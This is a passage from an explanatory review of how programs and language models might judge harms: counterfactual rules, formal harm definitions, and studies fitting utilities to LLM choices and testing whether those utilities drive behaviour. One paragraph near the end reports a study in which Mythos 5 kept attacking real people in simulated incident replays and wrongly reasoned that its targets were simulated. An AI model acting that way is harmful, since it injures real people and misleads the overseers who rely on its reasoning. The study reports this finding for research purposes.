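The program needs a rule for proving counterfactuals. The rule is that "if P were true, Q would be true" holds if some of the known facts are consistent with P and, together with P, prove Q. This is too permissive because it can prove contradictory conclusions. Suppose Cara stopped Ben from stabbing Ana, and the program knows that Ben attacked, that he stabs Ana if he attacks and nobody stops him, and that Ana has no wound. It can use the first two facts to prove that Ana would have had a wound if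 nobody had stopped Ben, or the third alone to prove that she wouldn't. A structural causal model avoids the contradiction because it recomputes everything that depends on Cara's act, including whether Ana is wounded.

The program took 0.8 seconds to prove the first half of the requirement and 8.4 seconds to prove the second. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also ran it on 16 small logic problems, where a true counterfactual took 2.5 seconds on average. These tests measure whether the proofs are feasible, not whether the verdicts match people's.

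A newer proposal, *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Varshney, 2026), includes intention in the causal model itself. It gives equations for a psychological theory in which every moral judgement involves an agent who intends harm and a victim who can suffer. Wrongness depends on how intentional the act seems and how much the victim suffers. To judge an event, people imagine it without the intention and ask whether the harm would still have happened. If so, they call it a tragedy instead of a wrong.

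This is the simple comparison again, so it should fail in cases of preemption. If a falling shelf would have given Ana the same wound a second after Ben stabbed her, the harm would have happened anyway, but nobody would call the stabbing a mere tragedy.

One way Varshney thinks people depart from an ordinary causal model is by inferring intention from the outcome. In a well-known experiment, a company boss who cares only about profit starts a programme that affects the environment. People say he harmed the environment intentionally when the side effect is bad, but not that he helped it intentionally when the side effect is good. In the equations, the act therefore leads to suffering, and the suffering in turn affects perceived intention. A program built this way couldn't remove the intention from a hypothetical case and leave everything else unchanged, because the suffering would restore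 some of it.

Varshney's equations also need more work. A first sketch calculates wrongness by multiplying intention, vulnerability and causation, so a failed murder that hurts nobody scores zero. Yet Varshney notes that people judge a failed murder more severely than an accidental killing. Varshney calls the multiplication a placeholder, and presents the paper as a mathematical version of an existing theory, without new evidence that people think this way.

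### How much of this needs numbers

| Method | What it needs to know about outcomes |
|---|---|
| Means-ends rules and structural equations | Nothing about which is better |
| Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm | Only which is better |
| *Quantifying Harm* and Richens and colleagues' formula | How much better |
| Hypothetical retrospection about duties | Only the chance of breaking each duty |
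| Hypothetical retrospection about consequences | Which gamble is better, usually from expected utilities |
| Double effect | A number for each good and bad effect |

Some of the numbers are easy to remove. For double effect, the program could check whether the outcome of acting is better than the outcome of not acting, instead of adding up goodness. Without a threshold, though, it couldn't require the good to outweigh the bad by a wide margin. A simpler formula for harm is the chance that the person would have been better off under the default action. This requires probabilities but no utilities. For the two treatments it gives 0 and 0.1, as before, because survival and death are the only outcomes. If some outcomes are incomparable, the program can report a range by counting those cases first as harmless and then as harmful.

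Beckers and colleagues assign utilities between 0 and 1, but their definition uses only whether one is lower than another, so it could run on an incomplete ranking. The program would have to distinguish "no" from "no verdict". Suppose Cara is too far away to reach Ben and shouts to Ana to hand over her savings. Ana does, and Ben leaves. If the program holds fixed that Ben didn't stab Ana, she would still have her savings without the shout, so Cara harmed her. Whether it was strict harm depends on whether being stabbed would have been worse for Ana than losing the money, which is the comparison between B and D that the ranking leaves open. If the program treated the missing comparison as a "no", it would report that Cara strictly harmed Ana, although it could establish only that Cara spared Ana one harm by causing another.

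## Whether language models already rank outcomes

Every method so far needs somebody to write down harms, equations or a ranking before a program can judge Cara. A language model needs none of these. Anyone can paste in the knife story and ask whether Cara did right, and the model will write a fluent answer about the stabbing she prevented. If such answers are good enough, a programmer has little reason to build anything else.

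Whether they are good enough depends on three separate questions:

- Do the model's moral answers match people's?
- Do its comparisons between outcomes fit one consistent ranking?
- Does that ranking affect what the model does?

A language model could rank outcomes with perfect consistency and still treat a bruise as worse than a stab wound. Even if its ranking matched people's, its actions might not reflect it.

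### Models, lay people and philosophers

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026), presented at IASEAI 2026, a conference on safe and ethical AI, reports two experiments comparing people with six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. In answering a story, each person or model had to identify the morally relevant details, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help.

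The first experiment used 12 vignettes from earlier research. Twenty-two members of the public answered three each, and 590 other people compared answers in pairs and chose the better one for each part. The second experiment used 12 new stories from an unpublished collection. The stories avoided morally loaded words and mixed relevant details with irrelevant ones. This experiment had 22 new lay writers and 586 new judges, and it added answers from professional philosophers.

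The table gives scores for spotting relevant details, calculated with a Bradley–Terry model of the judges' choices. The lay answers score 0, and the percentages show how often judges would prefer the model's answer to the lay one. A dash means no statistically significant difference.

| Model | Published vignettes | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | – |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
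| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

On the published vignettes, no model did significantly worse than lay people on any of the five parts. On the new stories, three models did worse at spotting what mattered, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing it. The models did not differ significantly from lay people in explaining the details or reaching a conclusion. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to use a language model to describe outcomes, because the models were weakest at description.

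The differences are modest, though, and have several possible causes. The new stories couldn't have been in the models' training data, so the models may have lost the benefit of familiarity as well as tidy writing. The judges also changed, from mostly North American to mostly British. Finally, Kilov and colleagues picked the best of several lay answers for each story but used each model's first attempt, so the lay answers weren't typical.

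It is also unclear how well the judges could recognise good moral reasoning. They rated the philosophers no higher than lay people on any part. On average, about 73% of the judges of a given pair sided with the majority, compared with the little over 60% expected from random votes in groups of that size. The experiments measure which answers people prefer to read, which is related to but different from whether a model's verdicts match theirs. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores don't show how well current ones would do.

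### When a story's alternatives change

A model that judges as people do should change its verdict when people would, for example when told that the victim was going to die anyway. For *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each of 62 moral stories from four psychology papers. In one story, a teenager is about to set off explosives by accident and bring down a building on himself, you and a crowd. You can stop him only by dropping a heavy block on his head, which will kill him. Most of the people asked (72%) thought this was permissible.

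People often judge a harm less bad if it was inevitable. ChatGPT, Claude v1 and GPT-4, the most advanced models of the time, showed the same tendency, and all rated inevitable harms as much more permissible than smaller models did. But no model clearly preferred harm as a side effect to harm as a means. Throwing a bomb onto a patio where it will hurt someone causes harm as a side effect, whereas throwing a guest onto the bomb to shield others uses harm as a means.

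The models' overall agreement with people was poor. Nie and colleagues sorted the stories by whether most people said the act was permissible, most said it wasn't, or opinion was close to evenly divided. GPT-4 did best, putting 42% of the stories in the right group. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would have got 47%, because opinion was divided on 29 of the 62 stories. GPT-4 did better where people agreed. Given one story in which most people judged the act permissible and one in which most didn't, it had a 74% chance of rating the first as more permissible.

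These models are now of historical interest. The method is also limited because it compares average answers across groups of stories, and stories with inevitable harm may differ from the rest in other ways.

More recently, Vallurupalli and Ferraro (2025), in *CoRE*, tested a skill that comes before judging an outcome. They asked six models which facts in a story its outcome depends on. In one story, Sam is afraid of monsters under the bed, and his dad gives him a "magic" blanket. Sam sleeps well because he trusts his dad. If he didn't, the outcome would probably change, but it wouldn't change if Sam were a girl. Five of the six models, including GPT-4o, were better at detecting that a fact was related to the outcome than that changing it would change the outcome.

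The same weakness would matter when a model judges Cara. It might notice that her distance from Ben is relevant and still fail to work out that she couldn't have stopped him from across the room. But Vallurupalli and Ferraro didn't ask for moral verdicts, and their models are no newer than Kilov and colleagues'.

In the experiment on Ann and Jill, Byrne and Timmons kept Ann's act the same and varied only what would have happened without it. This design is a good template for testing a current model. A researcher could give people and the model the same pairs of stories and compare how much their judgements shift. Agreement on single stories is weaker evidence, because a model can learn that "she stopped a stabbing" usually goes with approval without working out what would have happened if she hadn't.

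### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Even a model that disagrees with people might have a consistent ranking of its own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for one in 23 models, in four steps:

1. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot".
2. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question, usually ten times, and also swapped the order of the outcomes.
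3. They fitted a utility to each outcome.
4. They checked how well the utilities predicted choices that they hadn't used in the fitting.

For the third step they used a Thurstonian model, which resembles Bradley–Terry but treats each outcome's utility as a bell curve with its own average, μ, and variance, σ². The chance that the model chooses X over Y is:

> P(X over Y) = Φ((μ(X) − μ(Y)) / √(σ²(X) + σ²(Y)))

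Φ converts the result into a probability, using the standard bell curve. If X's average utility is 1 higher than Y's and both variances are 1, the model should choose X 76% of the time. If Y's variance is 7 instead, that falls to 64%, because Y's utility varies more.

The utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. The best-known models in the study were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the main result also holds for newer ones. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic.

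Some of that consistency may be easy to achieve, because three of Zhou and Ackerman's four topics were about saving some number of lives, either of people of a given religion or nationality or of animals of a given species. A model that nearly always saved the larger number would be very predictable. The fourth topic, political policies, didn't involve such numbers, and accuracy there was the lowest of the four. It was still 92.1%, so a preference for saving more lives can't fully explain the consistency.

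Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the models. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from these activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

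Each probe used the activations for one outcome at a time, so the model contains information about how good an outcome is before comparing it with another, much as a program that stores utilities would. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. To show that the model uses this information to choose, researchers would have to alter those activations and see whether the choices changed.

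A consistent ranking can also be one that few people would accept. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o's choices treated one Japanese life as worth about ten American ones. They fitted a curve to each country, in which saving *N* lives has a utility of *a* ln(*N*) + *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between their lives is *e*^(*g*/*a*), where *g* is the gap between their *b*s. With a gap of 0.23, the rate is only 1.26 to 1 if *a* is 1, but it is 10 to 1 if *a* is 0.1. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a slight preference between countries if the model's choices depend little on the number of lives.

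### Forced choices and wording

The models in these studies had to answer "A" or "B", which may have created some of the preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added a fifth point, "No preference", it chose that point in every comparison among all 11 countries.

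This is strong evidence against treating the exchange rates as GPT-4o's considered view of what lives are worth. But the forced choices weren't random, so they may still be meaningful. Training may have taught GPT-4o to give the neutral answer whenever it was available, leaving a bias that appeared only when it wasn't. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities, and ran this experiment on one model. Still, a program that models moral judgement needs the neutral answer, since most people would presumably give it too.

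Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model forced to choose between two options can express indifference by always picking the same position. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it picked "A" whichever option came first. It consistently picked the money when the amount rose to $10,000, and the car when the amount fell to $1,000. Counting "always A" as an even split made the utilities fit many models' choices much better, which supports this interpretation.

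But an even split could mean that the two are equally good or that they are incomparable. Testing which is true would require a much smaller improvement than $7,000. If GPT-4o also picked "A" every time between $3,100 and the car, but reliably preferred $3,100 to $3,000, its choices would have the same pattern as in the stabbing and robbery example, though the fitted utilities would not show it.

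A model's answers can also depend on how a question is presented. Khan and colleagues gave five models survey questions and changed only the format, for example by listing the possible answers in reverse order. This often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. But Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions or relabelled the options. These results are compatible, because an average over many answers can be stable when single answers aren't. A program that asks a model about Cara only once may therefore get an answer that depends on how the question is presented.

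Averaging can't remove every inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that the inconsistencies have a structure. One of its tests checked whether gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, satisfied a condition called strong stochastic transitivity on dilemmas from the Moral Machine. Under this condition, a model that usually chooses X over Y and Y over Z should choose X over Z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. The model's choices violated the condition even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

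The paper goes too far in treating such violations as evidence against every model that explains inconsistency as random variation around one ranking. The condition holds for Bradley–Terry, but it can fail in Mazeika and colleagues' version, where each outcome has its own variance. Suppose X, Y and Z have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, with variances of 0.25, 0.25 and 100. The formula then gives X a 92% chance of being preferred to Y, and Y a 54% chance of being preferred to Z, but X only a 58% chance of being preferred to Z. This last figure is low because Z's utility is very uncertain, even though the model has a single ranking.

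The better evidence is the finding in the paper's title, that several orderings predict the choices better than one. Such a model resembles the jury of complete rankings that can represent incomparable outcomes, although nobody chose the rankings in it. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numbers, such as how much a person would pay for a flight, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. The questions weren't moral, but the result suggests that a model's choices can follow a ranking more closely than its numbers follow a scale.

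### Whether the ranking affects behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking isn't only a product of the two-option format, although the models were still answering questions about preferences.

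Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the utilities also motivate the models. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate Chinese texts, as entries in a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. That outcome ranked in the top third of the model's own utilities in one version of each task, and in the bottom third in the other. A panel of three other language models judged the two entries without being told which was which.

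| What differed between the two entries | How often the first one won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, or no cause | 40.5% |

The models could evidently write better or worse, and the judges could tell. But the prospect of an outcome that a model ranked highly had no detectable effect on its writing. The last row shows an exception, since the models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. The researchers chose those causes because training had probably taught models to avoid them, without using the fitted utilities. So some outcomes affect how well a model works, but their positions on the fitted scale don't seem to explain the effect.

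An incentive is only one way for a ranking to guide behaviour. People who think a stabbing is worse than a bruise don't necessarily write better essays when that would prevent a stabbing. A more direct test is whether a model avoids an act that it judges harmful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, found that in simulated replays of a security incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, its attack rate didn't fall when researchers told it that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. While attacking, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, so it may have failed as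 much in describing the outcome as in ranking it.

### What an explicit ranking would add

A ranking that a programmer has written down is easy to inspect. The program that pairs harms derived all three rankings among endings A, B and C from one stored judgement, that a stab wound is worse than a bruise. Anyone who disagrees can find that judgement, change it and run the comparison again.

Changing a language model's ranking takes much more work. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small Llama model on 10,196 choices to make its preferences match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. A larger Llama model played six citizens for each question. They report that the retraining reduced the small model's political bias, including in scenarios outside the training data. A developer can therefore correct a ranking without writing the ranking down, but can check the correction only by asking the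 model more questions.

The main weakness of explicit rankings is that they cover so few situations. Genesis and MoralDM needed people to simplify or encode stories, and the network for cutting in line couldn't judge a new scenario. A language model will give some answer about almost any story. An explicit ranking also doesn't fix the weakness that Kilov and colleagues found, because it can compare only harms that a person or program has already identified. If the description leaves out that Ben's knife is made of rubber, the program will excuse Cara for the wrong reason, however good its ranking is.

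A programmer could combine the two approaches by having a language model list the harms and a separate program compare them. The model could also help write the ranking, since it can quickly compare every pair of harms on a long list. The evidence above suggests asking each question in both orders and in several wordings, with "equally bad" and "can't be compared" among the possible answers. People could then review the ranking, starting with any cycles. They would also need to look for biases, because a model that favours some nationalities in forced choices could bring the same bias into the ranking.

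Such a ranking would be useful even if the language model kept giving the verdicts. Suppose the model ranks a stab wound as worse than a bruise, but excuses a character who stabs someone to prevent a bruise. A programmer who notices the conflict knows to examine that verdict. A conflict doesn't always mean that the verdict is wrong, because people's judgements don't depend on harms alone. It is most likely to come from a mistake when the case involves only a greater and a lesser harm.

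If a language model chooses a program's actions and can override the ranking, it may rank an outcome as terrible and bring it about anyway. A planner that can carry out only the acts the ranking permits avoids this problem. It can still do harm by predicting the wrong outcome, and it needs a rule for situations that the ranking doesn't resolve.
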